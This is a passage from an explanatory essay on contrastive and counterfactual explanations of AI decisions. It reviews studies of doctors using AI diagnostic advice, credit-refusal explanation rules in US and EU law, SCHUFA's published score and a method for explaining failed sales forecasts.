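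GPT-4V rarely invented a symptom. More often, it applied a real medical criterion to a feature that was unclear in the image. For example, when the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V explained the prediction by citing a mismatch between the mole's two halves. A check for invented features would probably not have flagged this explanation. An explanation that compared the evidence for melanoma with the evidence for a harmless mole might have raised more doubt, but the study didn't test one.

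The physicians had a harder task, which was to name up to three possible diagnoses from photographs of many skin conditions. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without help, and the classifier's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The diagnosis alone gave the largest improvement, 25.8 points, and written explanations gave the smallest, 17.7, but the difference was not significant. Wrong diagnoses from the classifier had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy with any type of explanation.

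Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that expertise protects physicians from the classifier's mistakes. It may, but an accuracy of only 11.5% leaves little room for decline. The physicians also left much of the correct advice unused. The classifier was right in about 79% of cases, but the physicians' first choice was right in only about a third.

To separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the task, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students were more likely than the physicians to be "deferential", meaning right only in cases where the classifier was right (adjusted difference 6.7 points, p = 0.037). But someone who ignores the classifier and can't recognise the difficult conditions also counts as deferential under this definition. The result is therefore evidence that training helps, but it doesn't show that the whole benefit comes from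 resisting bad advice.

Written explanations did have one advantage for physicians, whose confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy (0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI).

The order of the two diagnoses may also matter. Half of the conditions showed the classifier's diagnosis first, and the other half asked for the person's own first. Among physicians with written explanations, seeing the classifier's diagnosis first raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the classifier's.

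Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged GPT-4V to write in a confident tone, and explanations worded differently could have different effects. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats of written explanation in an experiment with physicians.

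## What clinicians and patients need

Doctors already diagnose by comparison. A differential diagnosis is a list of the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, and the doctor narrows it down by looking for findings that fit one disease and not another. At each step the doctor asks something like "Why pneumonia rather than heart failure?" The foil, here heart failure, comes from medical training, so a program that explains a diagnosis is more likely to pick the right one than a program that explains a loan decision.

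### Comparisons that doctors already make

A doctor writing in NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems* says experienced physicians use "illness scripts", mental pictures of how a disease looks, who gets it and how it progresses. They match a familiar pattern almost without thinking, which frees them to notice a detail that doesn't fit, such as a recent trip abroad, and that may point to another disease. A feature attribution for the diagnosis mostly repeats the pattern the doctor has already matched. A contrastive explanation can address the odd detail if the program uses the other disease as the foil.

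How much explanation clinicians want seems to depend on how easily they could confuse the alternatives. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse told interviewers that software for allocating beds needs less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia that might be confused with COPD, a chronic lung disease. Medical experts in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) objected to a system that produced the same types of argument for every case, because they expected explanations to vary with a case's complexity or ambiguity. These experts seem to want more than a contrast, since the explanations they wrote themselves often combined several patterns, such as listing the symptoms that supported a diagnosis and adding that the case was a typical example of it.

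For treatment, the obvious foil is the standard of care, which is what most doctors would do for such a patient. Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021) worked with clinicians on a tool for choosing antidepressants and concluded, in *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, that such tools should explain, on request, any discrepancy between their predictions and the standard of care. Suppose the usual choice is drug A and the program recommends drug B. "B helps most patients with these symptoms" is a poor explanation if A helps them too. "The patient takes a heart medicine that is dangerous in combination with A" is a better one, because it gives the doctor a reason to choose B over A. If the program had recommended A, the doctor might not have needed an explanation.

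The comparison also gives the doctor a decision to make, which clinicians appear to value more than technical detail. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output in their existing work, while the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. Doctors may also want explanations for legal reasons. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025), based on interviews with ten physicians, reports that physicians feel both legally and ethically responsible for what happens to their patients. A doctor who departs from the standard of care on a program's advice would presumably want a reason they could defend later.

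### What a clinician can check

The invented diagnostic model ranked pneumonia above heart failure partly because the patient's record had a zero for swollen ankles. That zero may only mean that nobody looked. A clinician can examine the ankles, and swelling would reverse the diagnosis.

Even if the record is right, the clinician can ask whether the finding distinguishes the two diseases in this patient. Someone who takes diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, can have heart failure without swelling, and the model has no feature for medication. The clinician may also think of a disease that the model doesn't include, such as a blood clot in the lung.

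Patients can check part of an explanation. They know which drugs they take, and they may remember that their ankles were swollen last week. But most of them can't tell whether the absence of swelling counts against heart failure, or confirm a shadow on a scan. In the dermatology study, laypeople followed wrong diagnoses more often when a language model had written reasons supporting those diagnoses. According to Columbia DBMI, when a patient arrives convinced of a wrong diagnosis, the doctor has to talk them out of it as well as find the right one.

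Medical knowledge also helps people avoid mistaking a sign for a cause. Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* describes a model that predicted deaths in hospital partly from whether a priest had visited the patient. A counterfactual explanation might be that the model would have predicted survival if the priest had not come. This could be true of the model, but people know that keeping the priest away would not save the patient. The mistake is easier to make with a blood test. A patient who reads "The model would have given you a lower risk if this value had been normal" may try to lower the value, even though it may be only a sign of the illness.

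Clinicians have mixed views on the usual explanation formats. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, showed 11 Dutch clinicians a simple example with feature scores, a counterfactual and a set of rules. They suggest that the simplicity people often praise in feature scores may make them hard to believe. *Clinicians' Voice* also cites interviews by Tonekaboni and colleagues (2019), in which ten clinicians valued feature scores for drawing attention to particular facts about the patient. They found examples of similar patients less helpful, because two patients who look alike can have very different outcomes. A real comparison case, which worked well for the loan applicant and Ruth, may therefore be less convincing in medicine.

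Clinicians like a system more when it puts its result into medical terms. In *Comparison of SHAP and Clinician Friendly Explanations*, 63 surgeons and physicians judged advice about blood products for patients awaiting surgery. They rated how much they wanted to use the system often on a five-point scale. The average was 2.97 when they saw the result alone, 3.63 with SHAP scores, and 4.08 with SHAP scores and a clinical interpretation. These ratings measure how much clinicians liked the system, not whether the interpretation led to better decisions.

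### Three kinds of advice for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues measured the decisions themselves in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 radiologists in the United States the same 20 cases from the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis, and only a fully correct answer counted, so "metabolic toxicity" was wrong for a patient with manganese poisoning.

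The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

- a diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, with the five likeliest diseases in order and a short justification for each
- a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation

| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
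|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – | – |
| Diagnosis only | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | 2.5 (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

The ranges in the last column cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong. For the differential diagnosis, "followed" means the radiologist gave the first disease on the list.

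Radiologists given step-by-step explanations were more accurate than those given only a diagnosis, by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2), or a differential diagnosis, by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). They also accepted GPT-4's correct diagnoses more than 90% of the time. Radiologists rated the three kinds of advice about equally helpful, so their ratings would not have identified the best one. GPT-4 alone did better than any of the groups.

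### Why the list of alternatives did worse

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. They compare this with research on fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. People tend to judge these diagrams complete even when some causes are missing.

One of their cases shows how this could happen. A 59-year-old woman with melanoma of the eye had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and more masses in her liver. GPT-4's list was metastatic carcinoma, orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumor, orbital sarcoma and sarcoidosis. It gave a reason why each of the last four was less likely, but omitted melanoma. The step-by-step explanation reached melanoma.

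The step-by-step explanation for the woman with melanoma only collects evidence in favour of melanoma, and the reasons for excluding other diseases are all in the differential diagnosis. *Medizinische Diagnosen*, LMU München's press release about the experiment, nevertheless describes the step-by-step explanations as covering image features, clinical clues and criteria for exclusion. At least in this example, the differential diagnosis was more contrastive than the step-by-step explanation, so the experiment is poor evidence that doctors benefit from reasons for ruling diseases out.

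The advice also differed in quality. The first disease in the differential diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, compared with four for the step-by-step explanations. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists with step-by-step explanations still did better. The researchers also compared accuracy in only those cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong. It was 95.8% with the differential diagnosis, 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the advice could make the most difference. Still, it suggests that the list format did little to reduce accuracy when the list's contents were as good as the other advice.

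The result is also less certain after adjustment for differences between the radiologists, such as experience and IT skills. Step-by-step explanations then outperformed having no AI by 15.1 points, but their reported advantage over the differential diagnosis fell to 3.9 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.325). The 3.9 may belong to another comparison, however, because that passage of the paper gives the same set of figures for two comparisons.

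None of the groups received a contrastive explanation in the strict sense. GPT-4 wrote reasons that sounded appropriate, but nobody calculated what had made it rank one disease above another. The list also compared GPT-4's first choice with four foils at once, and GPT-4 had chosen all four. A radiologist who suspected melanoma would have asked "Why carcinoma rather than melanoma?", and the answer might have exposed the mistake. A direct test would give every group the same diagnosis and change only the foil.

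Still, the experiment illustrates a risk of badly chosen foils. Sound arguments against four wrong diagnoses can make a fifth wrong diagnosis look convincing. Buçinca and colleagues suspected the same problem in their exercise experiment, where the foil was even worse than the AI's wrong answer.

Using the doctor's own suspicion as the foil would avoid this, but the doctor would have to form one before seeing the advice. Xu and colleagues want clinicians to commit to a diagnosis first, but Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis and had little benefit afterwards.

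### Earlier experiments with wrong advice

In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct, the confidence level shown with it, and the type of explanation. Some explanations highlighted the important part of the image, and others showed a similar image from an earlier case.

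When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with highlighting and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% of the time with highlighting and 26.1% with similar images. Highlighting also led them to decide faster. Neither the type of explanation nor the stated confidence significantly changed how much physicians said they trusted the assistant, although their behaviour showed more trust in highlighting.

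Neither type of explanation had a foil. A highlighted patch in the lower lung looks the same whether the physician is considering heart failure or a collapsed lung. It helps the physician find the evidence but not choose between two interpretations of it. This may be why highlighting helped when the advice was correct but didn't protect against wrong advice. The experiment didn't test a contrastive explanation, so it can't confirm this.

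Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, tested counterfactual explanations with seven therapists and ten laypeople, who used an AI model to help them judge how well stroke survivors performed exercises. One kind of explanation identified the features of the movement that mattered most to the model's assessment. The other was a counterfactual, a changed version of the movement that the model would have assessed differently.

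Therapists and laypeople both relied too much on wrong advice, but counterfactuals reduced this by 21% compared with feature explanations. Lee and Chew measured performance by the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Wrong advice lowered the therapists' score by 8.6 points with feature explanations and 2.8 with counterfactuals. It lowered the laypeople's score by 18.0 and 14.0 points, respectively.

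A therapist can compare the changed movement with what the patient did. If the counterfactual shows the patient raising an arm higher, but the therapist saw the arm go all the way up, something is wrong with the assessment. Laypeople have less idea of what a good movement looks like, which would explain why they benefited less. The study included only seven therapists and one task, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. In the insulin experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, contrastive explanations left laypeople following wrong advice.

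### Scans altered until the reading changes

A scan, like a movement, is easy to compare with a changed version of itself. An image counterfactual is an altered copy of the patient's scan for which the model predicts the foil. If the model classifies the original as pneumonia, for example, it classifies the copy as healthy. Like a heat map, the copy shows which region mattered, but it also shows what would have to be different there.

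Changing the pixels directly tends to produce the faint, meaningless changes that attackers use. Researchers therefore train a generator, a neural network that produces realistic images. *GANterfactual*, a method from 2022, uses a collection of scans with pneumonia and a collection without it. One network turns scans with pneumonia into healthy-looking ones, and another turns them back. Training rewards the networks for three things:

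- The altered scan looks like a real one.
- The return trip recovers the original, which helps preserve the rest of the patient's anatomy.
- The pneumonia model gives the foil for the altered scan.

The developers compared their counterfactuals with heat maps from LIME and layerwise relevance propagation in a study of people who were not experts in medicine or AI. Counterfactuals did better on understanding of the model, satisfaction, trust, emotions and people's confidence in dealing with the system. But laypeople can't judge whether an altered lung image is medically believable, and this is where the method is most likely to fail.

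A generator can learn any difference between the two collections, whether or not it relates to the disease. If the patients with pneumonia were older, or lay down for the scan while the others stood, the altered copy may show a younger chest or a different posture. A doctor comparing the two pictures then sees several changes and can't tell which affected the model.

The hospital's pneumonia model relies mostly on a marker in the corner of the scan. A generator trained on the hospital's scans would remove the marker along with the shadow on the lung, and a doctor would naturally attribute the changed prediction to the clear lung. One way to check is to restore the marker and the shadow separately. The model predicts pneumonia again when only the marker is restored, but not when only the shadow is, so removing the marker is what changed the prediction.

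This check is easy for a marker in one corner of the picture but much harder for age or posture, which can affect every part of it.

A generator may also erase things that matter to the patient. If the healthy collection contains no tumours, the generator might remove a small tumour next to the pneumonia. The altered scan could also look like a forecast of the lung after treatment, although the method does not predict recovery. A hospital that uses such images should at least label them as artificial and keep the original beside them.

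### What patients prefer

Patients may like counterfactuals more than their doctors do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients considered a clinical scenario. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, which describe what caused an illness and how, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning than the physicians were.

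A counterfactual seems to offer the patient something to do, which could account for the difference. But people can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood. The stand-ins also didn't have to live with the illness or act on the advice.

In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), people rated several styles of explanation for AI decisions in different settings. Complete explanations got the highest ratings overall. In a medical scenario, people also liked explanations that contrasted different results and their causes. Asking people what they like may therefore favour long explanations, even though short ones might be easier to use.

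Some of what patients need to decide on treatment isn't in the model. A doctor writing in NDTV describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer, who can each treat it now or wait. Treating it now carries a risk of incontinence and sexual problems. If a patient asks "Why treat it now rather than wait?", a contrastive explanation can help him understand how each choice would affect his chances. But he has to tell the doctor how much he minds the side effects.

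## What a refused borrower is owed

A refused borrower may get only a letter, while a patient usually hears a model's output from a doctor who can question it. The law determines much of the letter's content. Wachter and colleagues listed three reasons a person may want an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, or to get a better decision next time. The loan applicant, who has an income of 30 thousand, two years in the job and a debt ratio of 40, would need a different answer for each purpose.

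To understand the refusal, the applicant may only need to know how they differ from people who got loans. For example, most of those who narrowly passed may have earned more and been in their jobs longer.

To contest the refusal, the applicant has to see the recorded data and know which entries mattered. Suppose the lender's record still includes a loan that the applicant has paid off, and the true debt ratio is 20. The applicant needs to know that a ratio of 20 would have given a score of 0.2, so the mistake caused the refusal. If the lender had instead recorded an income of 30 when the applicant earned 33, the correct score would be −0.85 and the refusal would stand.

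To do better next time, the applicant needs a plan, such as earning 4 thousand more, staying in the job another year and cutting debt by ten points. The plan should leave out anything the applicant can't change, such as a past default. A complaint may depend on that same information, though, because the applicant can ask the lender to delete a default that never happened.

### Reason codes in the United States

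In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. Section 1002.9 of the regulation, as quoted by a user of the BankersOnline forum, requires a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal, including the principal ones. A lender can't just tell applicants that they didn't reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. Lenders usually choose the reasons from a standard list that gives each one a code, so the industry calls them reason codes.

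The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the regulation. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ways to derive the reasons from a score. Both compare the applicant's points for each feature with the average for a group, and the features with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The group can be people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or all applicants.

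Suppose the people who narrowly pass the invented lender's test average 40 thousand in income, five years in the job and a debt ratio of 40, while all applicants average 45 thousand, three years and a ratio of 30.

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average points, narrow passes | Shortfall | Average points, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
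| Years in job | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Debt ratio | −2.4 | −2.4 | 0 | −1.8 | 0.6 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, the main reasons for the refusal are time in the job and then income, and debt isn't a reason at all. Compared with all applicants, the main reasons are income and then debt. The commentary allows either list, although they are answers to different questions.

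Reason codes are loosely contrastive, because they leave out whatever the applicant shares with the comparison group. But they compare the applicant with an average, and nobody checks whether closing a gap would change the decision. If the applicant had been in the job as long as the average applicant who narrowly passed, the score would still be only −0.4, which is too low for approval. A debt ratio of 23.3 would be enough for approval by itself, but debt isn't in the first list.

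The notice doesn't have to include amounts, or even indicate whether a value was too high or too low. Under the commentary, a lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant's letter could read "length of employment; income", which partly explains the refusal but gives no target. The letter could also hide grounds for a complaint. If the lender had wrongly recorded the debt ratio as 40, the comparison with applicants who narrowly passed would leave out that ratio, the one entry the applicant needed to check.

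The commentary requires the lender to give reasons that describe factors it actually scored and to include every principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what a factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with creditworthiness. When a score falls in a grey area and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. The lender doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

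A lender that relied on a credit agency's score must also disclose to the borrower that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of credit enquiries. These factors explain the agency's score, so the lender must still give its own reasons for the refusal.

The calculation in the table is simple because the formula adds up separate points for each feature. A neural network doesn't assign separate points, so the lender has to estimate each feature's contribution with an attribution method. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP produces the same shortfalls as the comparison with all applicants if it uses all applicants as its baseline. For more complicated models, the lender also has to show that the estimates are faithful to the model, since the commentary requires the actual reasons.

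### What changed in 2025 and 2026

According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB's Circular 2022-03 covered creditors who use complex algorithms, including machine learning. The CFPB's position was that a lender had to give specific reasons for refusing credit, however complex its model was. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms from which many lenders take their reasons.

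The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency's statement that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". The agency also said its staff should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, explains how lawyers can still use them in court.

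The withdrawal removed the CFPB's interpretation but not the duty, which comes from the Act and the regulation. In August 2026, the commentary still required lenders to give the actual reasons and contained no exception for complex models. A lender that can't explain its model therefore seems to have the same legal problem as before, though it may worry less about the CFPB.

A newer rule changed Regulation B itself. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, it took effect on 21 July 2026, removed the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises the rule in the same way. Neither summary mentions a change to the notice duty, and the commentary on notices was still in place after the rule took effect.

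The rule may nevertheless make the notices less useful for contesting a refusal. The effects test, in the regulation since 1977, covered disparate impact, where a neutral policy disadvantages a protected group even if the lender didn't intend it. If the invented lender's emphasis on time in the job excluded many women who had taken career breaks, a letter citing "length of employment" could once have helped an applicant bring a claim under the test. The CFPB now says the Act doesn't allow such claims. NCLC objects that this contradicts 50 years of decisions by Congress, the courts and regulators, so the argument may continue in court.

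### The right to an explanation in Europe

In European law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

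Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, which could leave a refused borrower with nobody to explain the decision. The agency might say it only supplied a number, and the lender might say it doesn't know how the agency produced it. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). As the law firm Heuking (2026) explains, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the score is decisive in someone else's decision, such as whether to grant a loan. The agency then has to meet the requirements for automated decisions too.

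The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what the information must contain in a second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The agency that made the assessment told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested her credit was very good. The agency claimed it didn't have to disclose more because the rest was a trade secret.

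A court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should provide. The expert's list included the formula, CK's data, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. To allow checking, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule produced over a year.

The Court of Justice confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. But it held that a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not suffice, because neither is concise and intelligible. CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. The agency must also explain why its actual assessment differed from the good result it had sent her, which is a contrastive question whose fact and foil come from two different calculations.

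Paragraph 62 comes closest to a counterfactual. It says the Vienna court may find it enough to tell CK how far a variation in her data "would have led to a different result". The Court offers this only as one possibility, and it doesn't ask for the smallest change or for one that she could make. According to the judgment, the right exists mainly to let people give their view and contest the decision, so advice for a future application would be a side benefit.

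On this reading, the invented lender could write "We would have approved the loan if your debt ratio had been 23.3 or less" or "We would have approved the loan if you had been in your job five years longer." Paragraph 62 doesn't indicate which to choose, and an applicant checking for mistakes needs more than one. A fuller answer would give a figure like these for each of the three entries. The applicant would also need the recorded data, which Article 15 covers separately.

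Such an answer reveals more about the model than a single counterfactual does. The three changed applications all lie on the decision boundary, and three points not on one line determine a plane. Anyone who knew that the lender used a linear formula with these three features could therefore work out the whole boundary. The same answer would reveal much less about a more complicated model.

The Court of Justice of the European Union doesn't let companies settle such conflicts themselves. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule.

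### The rules that apply next

The EU's new consumer credit directive, (EU) 2023/2225, covers refusals more directly. Member states had to adopt it by 20 November 2025 and must apply it from 20 November 2026, according to the Austrian Parliament. When a credit check involves automated processing, Article 18 lets the borrower ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment, and a review of the decision. These rights apply even if the decision was only partly automated, as when a loan officer refuses a loan partly because of a score.

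Germany is adding a section on scoring to its data protection law at the same time. Under the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), anyone who produces such scores must, on request, tell the person:

- which of their data and which criteria went into the score
- the relative weights of the most influential criteria
- how informative the score is
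- what scores exist and who received them

People can also contest a decision that relies on a score and have a human make it.

Weights help a person understand a score, but they don't provide a counterfactual. The invented lender could truthfully say that a year in the job counts as much as 4 thousand of income. The applicant still wouldn't know how many years they needed, because that also depends on the pass mark.

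Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people affected by certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, another right to an explanation. The explanation covers the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so for many borrowers it may add little to the GDPR and the directive.

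The starting date isn't entirely clear. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so a borrower probably can't rely on it before 2 December 2027.

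### Publishing the score instead

All these rules assume that someone has to explain a score after the event. SCHUFA, a private company, has tried to make its score simple enough for people to work out themselves. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), says SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people. Its earlier score used about 250 data attributes, according to PwC Legal. BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score* says that a score with 12 published criteria replaced it on 17 March 2026.

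Each criterion earns a number of points, and the total runs from 100 to 999. SCHUFA says that individuals and companies now see the same score for the first time. It has published the points for each criterion, including these three:

| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 (a default recently settled) | 264 (none) |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past 12 months | 0 (three or more) | 117 (none) |
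| Age of oldest credit card | 0 (under six months) | 81 (at least 15 years) |

People can work out their own counterfactuals from such figures. For example, someone might have settled a default a year ago and made three separate credit card applications since. According to SCHUFA, a default settled a year ago earns 135 points and one settled two years ago earns 152, so waiting another year would add 17 points. Applying for no cards or accounts during that year would add another 117, according to SCHUFA's figures for enquiries. The person can see which change matters more without asking for an explanation.

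People can do little about other criteria. SCHUFA explains that the only way to get the full 81 points for a credit card is to keep one for 15 years. Someone with an unpaid default has no score to improve until they pay.

The published points explain the score but not the lender's decision. SCHUFA says its score is only part of the data banks use in a credit check. A borrower can find out why they have 695 points rather than 776, where the top band begins according to Expatica. But they can't tell whether 776 would have been enough for the loan unless the bank reveals its minimum score.

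Many companies also still use older scores. SCHUFA says that only about 25% of the companies that used its previous industry-specific scores have adopted the new one. It expects about half to do so by the end of 2026 and is giving them until the end of 2028 to switch, partly because banks generally need their supervisor's approval.

Transparency hasn't satisfied everyone. vzbv examined complaints made to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people said that their rating had fallen with the new system although their finances hadn't changed, and that SCHUFA answered their questions only in general terms. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts had a score of 695. The advice centres had recorded these cases because they were unusual, so the complaints don't show how common such problems are.

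Some of these people were asking for a contrast over time. They wanted to know why their rating was now "acceptable" when it had been "excellent" before. The 12 criteria explain the new rating, but the change of model caused the difference. To answer them, SCHUFA would also have to explain the old score, which used about 250 attributes.

Clear scoring rules can also push people towards behaviour that doesn't benefit them. Some people told vzbv that they had lost points for switching to cheaper providers and now felt they had to consider their score before changing provider. When the rules are published, people can easily find advice on raising their score and follow it, whether or not this makes them more likely to repay.

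Other complaints were about the criteria themselves. The new score includes time at the current address, and one person asked what their flat had to do with their finances. A list of points can't explain why that criterion should count at all. In the United States, a lender can cite such a factor without explaining its relevance. In Germany, from 20 November 2026, the Bundestag's law will allow only data that a recognised statistical method has shown to be relevant, and it will exclude address data altogether. If time at an address counts as address data, SCHUFA will have to remove it from the score.

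## What forecasters and chemists need

Borrowers can rarely experiment with a lender's decision. Sales forecasters and chemists have more freedom to experiment because the model assesses a shop or a molecule rather than them. They also usually know the field and can compare the model's predictions with real sales or laboratory measurements.

### Why a forecast was so far off

Forecasters often want an explanation because a forecast has failed. For *Why Does My Model Fail?* (2020), Lucic, Haned and de Rijke worked with Ahold Delhaize, a large Dutch retailer that was considering more complex models to predict its shops' sales. Its analysts were hard to persuade, especially when a model made a large mistake. The paper cites earlier research in which people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they had seen it outperform a human.

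The fact here is a forecast with a large error, and the foil is a reasonable forecast. The method, called Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions (MC-BRP), needs the real sales figure, so it can explain an error only afterwards. It works as follows:

1. It calculates the error of every forecast in the test data and finds the quartiles, Q₁ and Q₃. An error is large if it exceeds Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁). If a quarter of the errors are below 50,000 and a quarter are above 150,000, for example, the threshold is 300,000.
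2. It uses LIME to pick the five features that mattered most to the failed forecast.
3. For each of these features, it finds the normal range among records with reasonable forecasts and draws 10,000 random values from that range.
4. It puts each value into the failed record in place of the real one and runs the model again.
5. It keeps the altered records whose new forecasts are close enough to the real sales, meaning that the error is below the threshold.
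6. It calculates each feature's mean and standard deviation in the records it kept. The "reasonable range" extends one standard deviation either side of the mean.

The user sees a table like this one, which is based on an example from the paper.

| Feature | Value | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|
| Contract hours | 9,628 | 4,140–6,565 |
| Advertising costs | 18,161 | 8,290–15,322 |
| Transactions | 97,332 | 51,219–75,600 |
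| Staff | 226 | 95–153 |
| Floor surface | 2,014 | 972–1,725 |

The table also gives a trend for each feature, based on its correlation with the new forecasts. Here, predicted sales rise with all five features, and every value is above its range, so the forecast was presumably too high.

An analyst can use the explanation to check whether the shop really has 226 staff, or as a reason to treat forecasts for such large shops with more caution. The explanation is useful even though the analyst, unlike a borrower, wouldn't change the inputs to get a better result.

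The ranges in the table show which inputs would have brought the model's forecast close to the real sales figure. They do not show what the shop would have sold with those inputs, because Step 5 compares every new forecast with that same figure, even though a shop with half the staff would probably have sold less.

The ranges also give only a weak warning of large errors. All five values were outside their ranges in 48% of the forecasts with large errors, but also in 24% of the reasonable ones. Since only 4% of forecasts had large errors, about 92% of the forecasts with all five values out of range were reasonable. LIME on its own was even less informative, because it picked almost the same features for both groups. For example, advertising costs accounted for 18.8% of its choices for forecasts with large errors and 18.7% for reasonable ones.

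### Better understanding, but no more trust

Lucic and colleagues tested the explanations on 75 people from Ahold Delhaize and the University of Amsterdam, including data scientists, human resources staff and senior executives. Everyone had a short tutorial on modelling and saw a chart of predicted and actual sales. Then 44 saw MC-BRP explanations and 31 saw none.

The 44 participants answered three questions. Two asked whether a particular record would lead to a large error, and 84.1% of the answers to each were right. The third asked how the inputs would have to change to produce a reasonable forecast, and 75% got it right. Participants could answer by comparing each value in the table with its range, so the results show that most of them could read the table, but not that they understood the model better than they would have with another kind of explanation. The control group couldn't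 attempt the questions without the table, so it has no scores for comparison.

Both groups also rated four statements. People who had seen the explanations agreed more strongly that they understood why the model made large errors. They were no more likely than the control group to trust the model, support using it, or think its outputs were mostly reasonable. Among those who saw the explanations, the university researchers trusted the model more than the retailer's staff did, and more of them supported using it.

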